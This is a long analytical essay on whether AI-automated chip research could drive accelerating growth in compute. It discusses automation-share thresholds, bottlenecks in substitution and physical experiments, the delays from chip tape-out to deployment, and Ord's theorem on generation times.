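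A new generation of chips can bring a much larger improvement than the AI contributions with published figures, which are mostly refinements to individual circuits. A generation combines changes to the architecture, memory, networking and manufacturing process. Converge Digest reports that the TPU 8t, one of Google's latest chips, offers up to 2.7 times the training performance per dollar of its predecessor.

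AI has had a bigger effect on the software that runs on Jalapeño. OpenAI says that AI-written code for selected parts of one language model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. If gains of that size extended to whole models, each chip could support substantially more AI instances, but those gains would belong to the software loop.

Faster design can raise compute per dollar indirectly. If AI cut nine months from every chip project, each chip could use ideas nine months newer. At recent growth rates, that would give a one-time gain of 22–35% in compute per dollar, provided that improvements in manufacturing and memory also arrived nine months earlier. Speeding up design alone would achieve less. Shorter projects might also let designers learn from each chip sooner, which could raise the rate of later progress.

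Cheaper design makes little difference to chips that sell in huge numbers. By Sequoia's figures, human labour on a 3-nanometre design costs at most about $455 million, or 0.2% of NVIDIA's revenue in its 2026 fiscal year. Cheaper design matters much more for specialised chips. A $400 million labour bill adds $400 to the cost of each chip if a company makes a million, and $40,000 if it makes 10,000. If AI removed most of that bill, companies could afford to build chips for much narrower uses, including particular kinds of AI model. Some of those chips would do more work per dollar than the general-purpose ones they replaced.

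## Partly automated chip research and the inputs AI cannot supply

The rule that r must exceed 1 assumes that AI does all the research on chips, which is far from true today. For chip research alone, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) calculated in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that growth would begin to accelerate once AI took over 20% of the work. This low figure depends on how well AI labour is assumed to make up for a shortage of human labour. Under a less generous assumption, automating 20% would achieve very little.

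### How a partly automated workforce closes the loop

Davidson and colleagues combine the two kinds of labour by multiplying them:

**effective research labour = AI labour^f × human labour^(1−f)**

The automation share, f, is the fraction of research tasks that AI does. AI labour is the AI population counted in human-worker equivalents. If f is 0.2, doubling AI labour raises effective research labour by 15%, while doubling the number of people raises it by 74%.

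AI labour can still drive the loop because its supply grows with the economy. A more productive economy can spend some of its extra output on chips, which run more AI workers. Higher pay may also draw people into research from other jobs, but it does not increase the human population. The supply of ordinary machines also grows with output, but machines alone cannot sustain the growth because doubling them without adding workers less than doubles output.

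In this model, growth accelerates when

**fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(1−α) > 1**

The condition is easiest to understand by supposing that AI labour has just doubled. Each term is then the fraction of a further doubling that comes back through one part of the economy:

- **fY** is the share of tasks that AI does in producing ordinary goods and services. If it is 0.1, doubling AI labour eventually adds 0.1 doublings of output, and the economy can buy 0.1 doublings more chips.
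- **fS·rS** covers research on AI software. fS is the share of that research that AI does, and rS is the number of doublings in software efficiency for each doubling of research. More efficient software runs more AI workers on the same chips.
- **fH·rH** covers chip research in the same way. Better chips run more AI workers for the same money.
- **fA·rA/(1−α)** covers research in the rest of the economy, which raises output and so pays for more chips. α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and 1−α is the share that goes to labour. Dividing by the labour share adds the effect of the extra machines and buildings that a richer economy accumulates.

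If the sum is above 1, each doubling of AI labour leads to more than one further doubling. If it is below 1, the feedback raises the growth rate but cannot make growth accelerate indefinitely.

In the chip technology loop, spending and software are fixed, so the condition becomes fH·rH > 1. This is the earlier rule with the automation share, fH, included. When AI does all the chip research, fH is 1 and the condition reduces to rH > 1.

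Davidson and colleagues set rS at about 1, rH at 5, rA at 0.32 and the labour share at 0.6. Their value for rH comes from the historical record of chip research, which also supports values as low as 2 for AI chips. The table gives their thresholds and those the same condition implies if rH is 2.

| Tasks that AI takes over | Share needed if rH = 5 | Share needed if rH = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip research only | 20% | 50% |
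| Software and chip research, equally | 17% | 33% |
| All work in the economy, equally | 13% | 22% |

Chip research has a large effect because its returns are high. Automating 1% of it adds five times as much to the sum as automating 1% of the production of goods and services, and about nine times as much as automating 1% of research in the rest of the economy. Automating software research alone would bring the sum to 1 only if AI did all of it. In the 13% case, chip research accounts for about two thirds of the sum.

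It is hard to say how close the industry is to automating 20% of chip research, and nobody has published a measurement. The share has to cover all chip research, including the work of TSMC and ASML, and weight tasks by their importance. AI could write all the circuit code and still fall short of 20% if that code were a small part of the research.

The effect of automation grows steeply near the threshold. In a shorter article, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, calculate that automating 8% of all tasks would already double the economy's long-run growth rate. Once the sum is above 1, the model eventually reaches infinite output, though it can take a long time if the sum is only slightly above. With 15% of all tasks automated, the simulation gets there in 16 years, and with 20% in 9 years. (The running text of the paper has these two dates the wrong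 way round, but the note to its figure is correct.)

In another simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of everything else, and output becomes infinite within six years. That is sooner than with 20% automation everywhere, even though the sum is lower, at about 1.33 instead of 1.51. This is probably because AI software already improves much faster than chips do, so automating software research has a larger effect in the early years. Chip research contributes 0.25 to the 1.33, even though AI does only 5% of it. These dates are useful mainly for comparing how quickly the feedback would build up under different assumptions, and are not forecasts.

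### What one missing task can do

Multiplying AI and human labour together implies, oddly, that enough AI work on some tasks can make up for any shortage of human work on the rest. If f is 0.2, a thousand times as much AI labour gives four times as much research, even though the same people are still responsible for 80% of the tasks. A million times as much gives 16 times the research, and there is no upper limit.

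Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out bottlenecks, which they consider an important feature of the economics of AI. They made it to keep the main condition simple, then examined what happens without it.

Suppose that improving a manufacturing step requires proposing a change and testing it on a wafer. A laboratory proposes 100 changes a month and tests all of them. AI then takes over the proposals and produces 100,000 a month, but the laboratory still tests only 100.

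If every result needs one proposal and one test, the laboratory still gets 100 results, and the extra 99,900 proposals are useless. If output is instead the geometric mean of the number of proposals and the number of tests, the laboratory gets the equivalent of about 3,200 results.

The truth is probably in between, because a laboratory with more proposals can choose better ones to test. The elasticity of substitution, e, measures how easily one task can replace another, and Tadepalli set it at 0.61. It is 0 when tasks must come in fixed proportions and 1 in the multiplication formula. At 0.5, the laboratory would get the equivalent of just under 200 results, because better selection would make each test almost twice as valuable. Even an unlimited supply of proposals could at most double the value of each test.

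As in Tadepalli's model, there is also a limit when there are many tasks. If AI labour is unlimited, e is below 1 and people move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, research rises by a factor of at most:

**(1 − f)^(−1/(1−e))**

If the people cannot move, the exponent becomes −e/(1−e), and the limit is much lower. The table uses e = 0.3 and assumes that people did all the research at the start.

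| Share of tasks that AI does | Maximum rise if people move to the remaining tasks | Maximum rise if they cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.4-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 50% | 2.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 90% | 27-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 99% | 720-fold | 7.2-fold |

The right-hand column is important for chips because workers displaced by AI do little to relieve a shortage of equipment. A circuit designer whose job AI has taken over may be able to learn some process engineering, but cannot do the work of an etching machine.

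A loop that passed the 20% threshold would therefore stall early if the automation share stayed at 20%. Davidson and colleagues found that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough. The required speed follows from the limit above. For chip progress to keep accelerating, research effort has to rise by more than 1/r of a doubling each time the AI population doubles. Once AI labour is plentiful, this can happen only if the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking. At each doubling of the AI population, that share has to fall by more than a factor of:

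**2^((1−e)/r)**

With e at 0.3 and r at 5, people's share of the tasks must fall by about 9% each time the AI population doubles. If people start with 80% of the tasks, they can have no more than about 30% left after the AI population grows a thousandfold. With r at 2, their share must fall by about 22% per doubling, leaving them with less than about 7% of the tasks after the same growth.

If people cannot move to the remaining tasks, the requirement is harsher even at an r of 5: a fall of about 28% per doubling, leaving about 3% after a thousandfold increase. Because doublings get shorter during an explosion, AI would also have to learn the remaining tasks faster and faster, even though these would presumably include the hardest ones.

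### The weak-links case

Charles Jones, whose 1995 model supplied the growth equation for chips, and Christopher Tonetti argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) that automation will probably raise growth slowly. They treat tasks as links in a chain, with the economy's output depending on the weakest. Machines improve faster than people, so even as machines take over more tasks, people's slow progress on the rest holds back total output.

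Jones and Tonetti base their elasticity of 0.3 on studies of how easily businesses substitute machines for workers. One review argues for a mean of 0.3, and more recent papers find 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti say the elasticity between individual tasks should be no higher than these estimates, because businesses can also respond to expensive labour by automating more tasks.

The history of computers is further good evidence that the elasticity is below 1 for the economy as a whole, though it is weaker evidence about chip research in particular. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, and computers do far more of the economy's work. If the multiplication formula were right, computers' share of income should have risen as they took over more tasks. Instead, it has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that businesses spend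 a smaller part of their income on it and a larger part on scarcer inputs.

Jones and Tonetti give two examples of how strong the effect could be. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. Making it infinitely productive would raise output by only 2% if the elasticity were 0.5, and by less if it were 0.3. They assume that jobs a person can do remotely with a computer make up about a third of the economy. If AI could do all of those jobs with infinite productivity, output would rise by 18%. These examples hold everything else fixed, so they leave out any discoveries that infinite software or AI workers would make.

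A fuller simulation includes those discoveries. New ideas lead to better machines, which take over more tasks and help produce more ideas. Jones and Tonetti ran it at two speeds:

- If machines improve as they have in US business as a whole, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.
- If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth is above 6% by 2030 and close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

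The faster case shows how much weak links can delay an explosion. Jones and Tonetti calculate a measure of feedback that also has its threshold at 1, and in this case it is about 2. Yet this case takes about 40 years to reach infinity, while Davidson and colleagues' simulation with a sum of only 1.51 took nine. The two measures are not exactly the same, but most of the difference in timing probably comes from the assumptions about bottlenecks and how quickly AI takes over tasks.

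The historical measurements behind these results are very uncertain. To estimate how many tasks machines had taken over since 1950, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to list the tasks in each industry and judge when each had become automated, a measurement they call "heroic". On their main estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points per year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's figure, that minimum falls to 0.1 points, leaving little evidence that machines have improved much faster than people.

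Critics also think growth in the simulations picks up too slowly. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth in the fastest scenario of a newer version reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because they think AI will automate work earlier than Jones assumes. The two could disagree about this even if they accepted the same elasticity. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, similarly contrasts the slow growth Jones and Tonetti find with Davidson and colleagues' conclusion that fast enough automation can overcome bottlenecks.

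The chip technology loop involves a much narrower range of tasks than the whole economy, so it could accelerate while much of the economy did not, provided that AI could do those tasks. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, including running a kindergarten classroom, playing professional sports and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, but chip research needs none of these. Another of their examples, rewiring an old building, is closer to what a chip laboratory needs, because someone has to install, repair and modify its equipment.

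Charles Jones describes another weak link in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Computers calculate extremely fast, but people still have to decide which hypothesis to test. This is still true of most chip projects, but it seems less likely to last than the need for equipment, because choosing what to test is a cognitive task that better AI might learn.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that verification will be the final weak link. Even if AI did 99% of the work, the 1% that people did to check it could hold back the rest. A chip company has a reason to keep human checks, because a missed error can require a new set of masks, which is expensive. The company could relax these checks once AI reviewers had proved more reliable than people, but it would still need wafers.

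### Wafers, machines and know-how

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025; not the economist Charles Jones) models research with people and machines as inputs, where the machines include microscopes and other instruments as well as AI. In this model, the effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it can do, how well it does them and how strongly the other tasks hold it back.

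In the model, a small improvement in machines speeds up research by the percentage improvement multiplied by the machines' share of the research budget. If machines account for 30% of a laboratory's spending, making all of them 1% more productive speeds up research by 0.3%. Unless machines also take over new tasks, their share of the budget falls as they improve, so each further improvement matters less.

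Chip companies could use this to check their own accounts for signs of bottlenecks. Suppose AI becomes much cheaper but continues to do the same tasks. If AI's share of the research budget stays constant, the multiplication formula is roughly right. If its share falls while spending shifts towards test wafers and equipment, those inputs are becoming the bottleneck.

Test wafers are the most obvious physical input. To find out whether a new material works, a process engineer has to run it through real machines and measure the result. AI can get more information from each wafer, for example by fitting more test structures onto it, but it cannot learn how an unfamiliar material behaves just by producing more proposals.

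The experiments also need time on expensive equipment, such as ASML's scarce EUV lithography machines. Using one for research may take it away from commercial production. If a manufacturer moved a tenth of its capacity to experiments, it would make 10% fewer chips, and each would have to be 11% better to provide the same total compute. Good experiments could easily make up for the lost production over several years, but the AI population would grow more slowly in the meantime.

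Money is probably the least scarce of these inputs. NVIDIA's annual operating income is now about equal to Davidson's earlier estimate of what the whole semiconductor industry spends each year on factories and equipment. If AI chip research looked profitable enough, companies could pay for many more laboratories. They would still have to wait for suppliers to build the machines, so a sudden rise in spending might at first mostly raise prices.

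Some of what AI lacks is knowledge that nobody has written down. An experienced engineer may recognise the likely cause of a fault from a pattern of defects, or know that two supposedly identical machines behave slightly differently. An AI model cannot learn this from published papers. Chipmakers do have records from their machines and past experiments, and an AI with access to them might recover much of what engineers know. Once one instance had learned it, every other instance could use it. But TSMC and ASML would have to share closely guarded information with an AI system, and some of the knowledge may exist only as skill that people learned by doing the work.

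*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) defines bottlenecks in a way that helps separate permanent ones from temporary shortages. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the supply of that task also grows without limit, or when an extra unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. Know-how might stop being a bottleneck once AI had learned it, but physical testing would remain one as long as each new generation of chips needed some real experiments. The paper assumes that physical bottlenecks exist and works out the consequences, so it is not evidence that chip research has them.

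Counting equipment also raises the 20% threshold, which treats all chip research as labour. If thinking makes up only 60% of the inputs, as Forethought assumed, and the physical inputs stay fixed, AI has to do a third of the thinking to pass the threshold when r is 5, and 83% when r is 2. These figures may still be too low, because they use the multiplication formula, in which more thinking can always make up for missing equipment.

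### Whether better thinking can save experiments

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had worked together at Epoch AI, made a broader version of this objection on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025. They doubted that adding a huge number of AI researchers would by itself produce an intelligence explosion, because research also needs experiments, equipment and progress in other industries. Erdil compared research to an army, which benefits from excellent leadership but will not get very far with only 100 soldiers.

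Most of their evidence came from AI software, where experiments use compute. Besiroglu said progress in algorithms had sped up at about the same time as the growth in compute, and important innovations tended to come from companies with many chips. Several well-known advances were also ways to use hardware better. Patel answered that companies with less compute had sometimes overtaken richer rivals, as OpenAI once did with Google DeepMind. The timing alone does not prove that compute caused the progress, since a growing industry would add researchers and chips at the same time.

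Patel also described a survey by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in which AI researchers estimated that with a thirtieth of their compute they would make about a third of their usual progress. If that is right, researchers who thought 30 times as fast but had no additional compute would progress about ten times as fast, rather than 30 times, because experiments would hold them back.

Erdil objected that an individual researcher with little compute can still learn from others who have more, so the loss might be much larger if everyone's compute fell by a factor of 30. Besiroglu added that the best evidence would come from an industry that gained many more researchers but kept the same equipment, but industries rarely expand that way. The history of chip research doesn't provide this evidence either, because research staff and laboratories grew together.

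They also doubted whether AI could do research at all, based on the models of early 2025. Those doubts have become outdated faster than their point about experiments, which would apply to researchers of any ability.

For chips, their objection is partly about supply. Erdil pointed out that the semiconductor industry depends on materials and equipment from around the world, and that doubling the whole supply chain would be very hard. That is mainly an argument against rapidly making more chips. The chip technology loop can improve the chips that existing factories produce. It still needs new equipment for research and for each improved process, but this may be much less than doubling the industry would require. Erdil also accepted that the case for a feedback loop becomes much stronger once hardware improves along with software.

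AI could speed up chip research without more physical trials by helping researchers learn more from each one. Patel made this argument about software, reasoning that if AI reduces the compute needed to train a model, researchers can run more experiments with the same total compute. A chip laboratory could similarly learn more by choosing its tests more carefully or replacing some of them with simulations.

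The gains would not have to be enormous. Suppose a laboratory's supply of wafers never grows, and research effort depends entirely on how much useful information it gets from them. With an r of 5, each doubling of chip quality requires about 15% more information per wafer to keep the growth rate constant. With an r of 2, it requires about 41% more. The experiment at Lam Research, in which an engineer and an algorithm together halved the cost of tuning an etching step, suggests that improvements of this size are possible. A similar saving across all of chip research would keep the growth rate constant for five doublings of chip quality with an r of 5, or two with an r of 2, after which the laboratory would need another improvement of the same size.

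Simulation also gets cheaper as chips improve. A laboratory that can replace physical trials with calculations needs less equipment and more compute, which the loop supplies. This already works well for circuit design. Engineers know the rules of digital logic exactly, so they can find most errors before anyone makes a chip, and more compute lets them check more cases.

Manufacturing is harder to simulate. Engineers can calculate how light passes through a lens, but a simulation of a new material may leave out an impurity or a chemical reaction that nobody knows about. A laboratory would have to run real trials to find the mistake, and would need the most trials for radically new processes, where existing data are least useful. An AI that had learned from thousands of earlier processes might guess better than a human expert and need fewer trials, but it would probably still need some.

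Robots could ease another part of the bottleneck by doing some of the physical work in laboratories. In November 2026, Erdil, by then at Google DeepMind, expected that within about a year AI would be able to control robots at roughly human speed for simple tasks such as folding laundry. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil's median date for full automation was still 2040. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that AI software research alone, on a roughly fixed stock of compute, would produce an intelligence explosion within three years. That estimate doesn't cover the chip technology loop, in which compute also improves.

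The objection is therefore weaker for NVIDIA's designers than for TSMC's process engineers. A large AI workforce with good simulators could make many design improvements with little extra equipment. Once further gains depended on new manufacturing processes, it would need wafers and machine time.

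## The delay between a better chip design and a larger AI population

A better chip design adds no AI workers until the chips are made and installed, which currently takes more than a year after the designers finish. This delay is part of the loop's **generation time**, the time for one full cycle from AI research to more AI workers running on the improved chips.

### From a finished design to running instances

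NVIDIA's newest AI system, Vera Rubin, recently went through the whole sequence:

- **August 2025:** NVIDIA had taped out the system's six chips, and TSMC was making the first copies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*.
- **Early 2026:** Williams, in *Nvidia Vera Rubin GPU samples ship to customers ahead of 2026 ramp*, reported that customers were receiving their first samples, which they use to test their own hardware and software. TSMC began mass production at about the same time, according to Wccftech.
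- **October 2026:** NVIDIA had started shipping complete systems, and at least five cloud companies had them running, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026).

That is about 14 months from tape-out to useful work. The individual steps overlap somewhat, so their durations don't simply add up:

1. **Making and testing the first chips.** TSMC turns the design into masks and makes a few wafers, and NVIDIA's engineers check the chips for faults. Tom's Hardware estimates that a complex chip can enter production in 9–12 months if the first version works. A mistake in the design would add months.
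2. **Volume manufacture.** SemiAnalysis reports that a wafer takes about three months to get through the factory on TSMC's 5-nanometre process, and much longer on the 3-nanometre process, which Rubin uses.
3. **Packaging and assembly.** The processors then have to be joined to memory and built into racks. Rubin took five to nine months to get from mass production to the first shipments. Subtracting the time in the wafer factory leaves at most a few months for this step.
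4. **Installation.** Epoch AI's estimates of the chips sold and the chips running at the end of 2025 imply that the running stock was about two and a half to five and a half months behind sales.
5. **Starting the AI instances.** This can be very quick. Microsoft's *Maia 200* reports that AI models were running on the company's new chip within days of the first packaged part arriving.

OpenAI's Jalapeño is on a similar schedule. Shan and colleagues date the start of the project to mid-2024 and count 16 months to tape-out, which puts tape-out in late 2025. By June 2026, OpenAI had sample chips running in its laboratory and planned the first deployment for the end of the year. On that plan, a little over a year would pass between tape-out and deployment, compared with nine months for the design. Even if AI had designed the chip in a day, more than half of the delay would have remained.

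### New processes and new lithography

Rubin and Jalapeño are new designs for existing manufacturing processes. A new process takes longer than a new design because the manufacturer has to get it working before anyone can sell chips made with it. TSMC usually begins with about a year of risk production, making chips before the process is fully proven.

AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update* reports TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei's schedule for the 3-nanometre process. Risk production would start in 2021 and volume production in the second half of 2022, but the first revenue would arrive in early 2023 because wafers take so long to get through the factory. The schedule doesn't include the years of research before production.

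AI chips may not use a new process straight away. Rubin reached customers about four years after TSMC planned to start volume production at 3 nanometres. Defects in a new process affect large chips more than small ones, which gives AI chip designers a reason to let phone companies use it first. If AI chips became the main customers for a new process, the gap might shrink.

New manufacturing processes are also arriving less often. Shilov (2022) wrote in *TSMC Roadmap Update* that TSMC used to introduce one every 18–24 months, but that its development cycles were getting longer. The gap between its 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre processes was about three years.

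Once a process works, it still has to spread through the factories. TSMC planned to start 2-nanometre production at five facilities in the first year, which Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* calls unprecedented. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) reports that TSMC expected to make nearly 100,000 2-nanometre wafers per month by the end of 2026, alongside 180,000 at 3 nanometres. Even with that expansion, the newer process would account for only a little over a third of the two combined.

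A successor to today's EUV lithography would take longest. Engineers would have to invent a new way of printing circuits, build reliable machines, and develop a manufacturing process around them. Ord mentions it in passing as an example of a feedback loop that takes decades, though this is not a careful estimate and is based on human researchers. A feedback loop that relied on new chip designs could repeat several times before a single change in lithography was complete.

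### Why the AI population grows more slowly than chips improve

Old chips stay in use when new ones arrive. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and buys another 50 each year. If its designers double the quality of new chips, the same yearly budget buys 100 units instead of 50. After one year, the company has 200 units rather than 150, so doubling the quality of new chips has raised its total compute by only 33%.

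| Years after the new chips arrive | Compute with old design | Compute with new design | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 150 | 200 | 33% |
| 2 | 200 | 300 | 50% |
| 4 | 300 | 500 | 67% |
| 10 | 600 | 1,100 | 83% |

The gain approaches 100% but never reaches it unless the company retires its old chips. A company short of electricity or space might retire them early to make room for chips that do more work per watt.

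The example also overstates the gain, because it assumes that every new chip uses the new design from the first day. Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of shipments (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). That was about 19% of NVIDIA's data center revenue, even though NVIDIA described Rubin as the fastest product ramp in its history. If the new design's share of purchases rose steadily from 0% to 100% over the first year, the company in the example would end the year with 175 units, a gain of only 17%.

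Better chips raise total compute sooner when the stock of chips is growing fast. The world's AI compute has recently been tripling each year, so a stock of 100 units would gain 200 in a year rather than 50. Doubling the quality of new chips would then give 500 units after a year instead of 300, or 67% more. But most of the recent growth comes from rising budgets, which stay fixed in the chip technology loop.

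The number of AI instances doing chip research could grow faster than the total AI population, because companies could move compute from other work. If 1% of the world's AI compute went to chip research, raising the share to 10% would make that workforce ten times as large without any new chips. This could speed up the loop at first, but only until companies ran out of compute to move.

Shulman told Patel that he considered chip design less important for an intelligence explosion because better software can avoid most of this delay. In the example, software that let each chip run twice as many instances would double the AI population as soon as the company installed it. After a year, the company would have the equivalent of 300 units, compared with 200 from the better chip design.

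Some software improvements also involve a delay. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, though improvements made after the main training can take much less. The software loop could therefore repeat at least four times in a year, while a chip taped out at the start of that year might still be in testing at the end. Forethought infers that even if AI took over software and chip research on the same day, software would drive most of the progress at first.

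This argument seems right for the first year or two. It is weaker for the long run, because a delay affects how soon a feedback loop starts but does not determine how much improvement the loop can eventually produce.

### Ord's theorem about growth in steps

The growth equations used for the loop treat progress as continuous, so that a slightly better chip immediately adds a few AI workers, who immediately improve chips a little more. Ord argues that the steps in the real process matter, and compares the process to feedback between a microphone and a speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. Steps that short are hard to hear, but each step in chip research lasts a year or more.

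Ord's model counts trips round the loop. Write Hₙ for hardware quality after n trips and Tₙ for the generation time of the nth trip. (Ord uses A, for AI capability, but the mathematics is the same.) Growth is *singular* if the model reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord proves that this happens exactly when both of these conditions hold:

- **T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.** Ord calls this the Zeno condition, because it allows infinitely many trips in a limited time.
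- **The improvements from all the trips add up to infinity.** Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only a finite number of trips can finish before any given date. Each trip adds a finite improvement, so H is still finite on that date. If the improvements have a finite total, H can never exceed it, however many trips there are. If the generation times have a finite total and the improvements add up to infinity, infinitely many trips finish by a certain date, and H passes every finite level before then.

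For growth to be singular, generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. Generation times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on years add up to two years, so even an improvement of the same fixed size in every generation would produce singular growth. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on years also approach zero, but so slowly that their sum is infinite.

Ord illustrates the theorem with two extreme cases. In the first, which is not singular, the nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies H by 2 to the power H. In the second, which is singular, the nth trip takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to H.

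Whether growth is singular can matter little in practice, because it depends on what happens after infinitely many trips, and anyone living through an intelligence explosion would care much more about the first few. Starting from H = 1, the first case gives a value with 620 digits after four trips, which take just over two years. The second case does not reach infinity for about 100 years, and after 50 years H has risen by only about 69.

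The theorem is more useful for showing what would make growth singular, meaning that H reaches infinity in a finite time. Growth can become singular only if the trips get shorter, however large the improvement on each trip. This is why Ord distinguishes generation time, the length of a trip, from doubling time, which also depends on the size of the improvement. If every trip takes a year but successive trips multiply H by 2, 4 and 16, the doubling time keeps halving while the generation time stays the same.

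### A minimum generation time

Suppose every trip round the loop takes at least some fixed time, perhaps because a wafer has to spend several months in a factory. Infinitely many trips would then take infinite time, so the first condition fails and growth cannot be singular.

Solomonoff's series of generation times (2 years, 1 year, ½ year and so on) meets both conditions, because the times add up to four years and the doublings never stop. The table shows what happens if the generation times stop shrinking once they reach a minimum, while each generation still doubles hardware quality.

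| Shortest possible trip | Improvement after 4 years | Time until chips are about 1,000 times better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No minimum | Infinite | 4.0 years |
| 1 month | 64-fold | 4.3 years |
| 6 months | 16-fold | 7 years |
| 1 year | 8-fold | 11 years |
| 2 years (no speed-up) | 4-fold | 20 years |

A one-month minimum removes the infinity but hardly delays the thousandfold improvement. A one-year minimum has a much larger effect, making growth exponential from the second doubling onwards, but chips still improve about twice as fast as they would without the feedback.

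In the table, faster researchers can only finish each trip sooner, but they might instead fit more improvement into the same trip. Suppose that a new generation of chips always takes one year, and that researchers who work 30 times as fast achieve 30 times as many doublings in that year. Starting from Solomonoff's pace of one doubling every two years, chips would be about 31 times better after four years and more than a million times better after five. Growth would still not be singular, but it would pass any plausible physical limit almost as soon as the original series does.

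The fifth year in that example needs about 15 doublings in a single generation of chips. The researchers would have to make all of those improvements without testing any of them on a real chip until the end. This is hard to believe, especially for improvements in manufacturing. Two or three doublings from better architecture are easier to imagine. Chip progress would therefore probably be much closer to the table than to the million-fold case.

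Ord expects something similar for AI progress in general. In his account, growth is exponential at first, while people do the research. As AI takes over, generation times fall and the growth rate rises. Once generation times reach a minimum, growth becomes exponential again at a faster rate, and it eventually levels off as improvements run out.

Growth can be dangerously fast without being singular. In Ord's example, some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would be about 310 times as high after a year, though it would never become infinite. Ord also points out that AI could make research ten times as fast without any further acceleration. Compute per dollar has recently risen by 30–49% a year, so fitting ten years of progress at that rate into one year would multiply it by 14 to 54.

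A few rounds of data could not show which kind of growth was under way, because singular growth depends on whether generation times can keep falling. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times. For the chip technology loop, the equivalent would be the time from the start of a design to the first large installation of the chips, broken down by step. The breakdown would show whether AI was shortening the whole process or only the design work.

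### Which delays AI could shorten

Design is the easiest part to speed up, but better checking of the design would also shorten the steps after tape-out. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA simulates its chips on its own supercomputers so that the first version works. Each time AI helped avoid a second version, it would save months. A company that trusted its simulations enough might even order chips in volume without waiting for test chips, though it would risk having to throw away the whole batch.

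AI could also prepare software before the hardware arrives. Microsoft developed Maia 200's chip, network and software together and tested some of the most complex parts early. The company says the time from the first chip to the first rack in a data center was less than half that of comparable projects, but doesn't give the number of months. Customers could similarly use AI agents to adapt their own programs to a new chip.

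Better design can also speed up assembly and installation. NVIDIA removed the cables, fans and hoses from Vera Rubin's computing trays, which cut assembly time. Its partners also plan to build complete systems inside containers and test them before delivery, according to TechPowerUp. AI might find many more improvements like these, but people or robots would still have to assemble the machines and connect them to power and cooling.

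Wafer processing is much harder to speed up. SemiAnalysis estimates that the 3-nanometre process uses 30–35 EUV exposures per wafer to print the finest patterns. ASML's current machine can expose 230 wafers an hour, so a wafer's EUV exposures take less than ten minutes in total. The rest of the three months or more goes into other steps, such as adding and etching away layers of material, and into waiting for the next machine. Better scheduling could reduce the waiting. Factories can already rush a few urgent wafers through, but only by making other wafers wait longer. To speed up all of them, a factory would need spare machines or a process with fewer steps, and the number of steps has been rising.

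Waiting for new equipment is slower still, and a new factory takes years.

With today's factories, an AI that designed a faultless chip in a few weeks would still have to wait three months or more for the wafers, plus time for packaging, assembly and installation. The shortest possible cycle from starting a design to installing the chips is therefore perhaps six to nine months. With that minimum, and if each cycle doubled hardware quality, Solomonoff's series would take seven to nine years to make new chips 1,000 times better, and the installed stock would lag behind them. This assumes that better designs alone could provide all ten doublings. Any improvement that needed a new manufacturing process would take longer.

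Forethought thinks the delays could shrink a great deal. In its account, AI first automates the work with the shortest delays, and the resulting progress produces inventions that shorten the rest. It considers the possibility that factories could eventually make chips in a day. Its main evidence that computing hardware could multiply that fast is that a population of fruit flies, brains included, can double in days. Forethought notes that, unlike a chip, a fly's brain can't run many different kinds of software, and that flexible hardware might take longer to make.

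The fruit flies are weak evidence about silicon chips, which factories build layer by layer at high precision. They do suggest that the three months is due to the current manufacturing method rather than a law of nature. But a company that invented a much faster method would first have to test it, build the equipment and install it in a factory, all at the old, slow pace.

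## How far chips can still improve

The number of doublings the loop can produce depends on how far chips are from their physical limits. The growth equation doesn't include these limits. As Ord notes, it treats diminishing returns the same way however good the technology becomes, so in the equation improvements get harder but never run out.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that chips could improve about 100-fold (about 6.6 doublings) within the current technology. They could improve about a million-fold (about 20 doublings) if they approached Landauer's limit, a physical minimum for the energy that ordinary computing uses.

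Both estimates are about energy efficiency, measured in operations per joule, while hardware quality is compute per dollar. The AI population depends on both, because a company has to buy its chips and then find the electricity to run them:

**compute it can run = the smaller of (chip budget × compute per dollar) and (electric power × operations per joule)**

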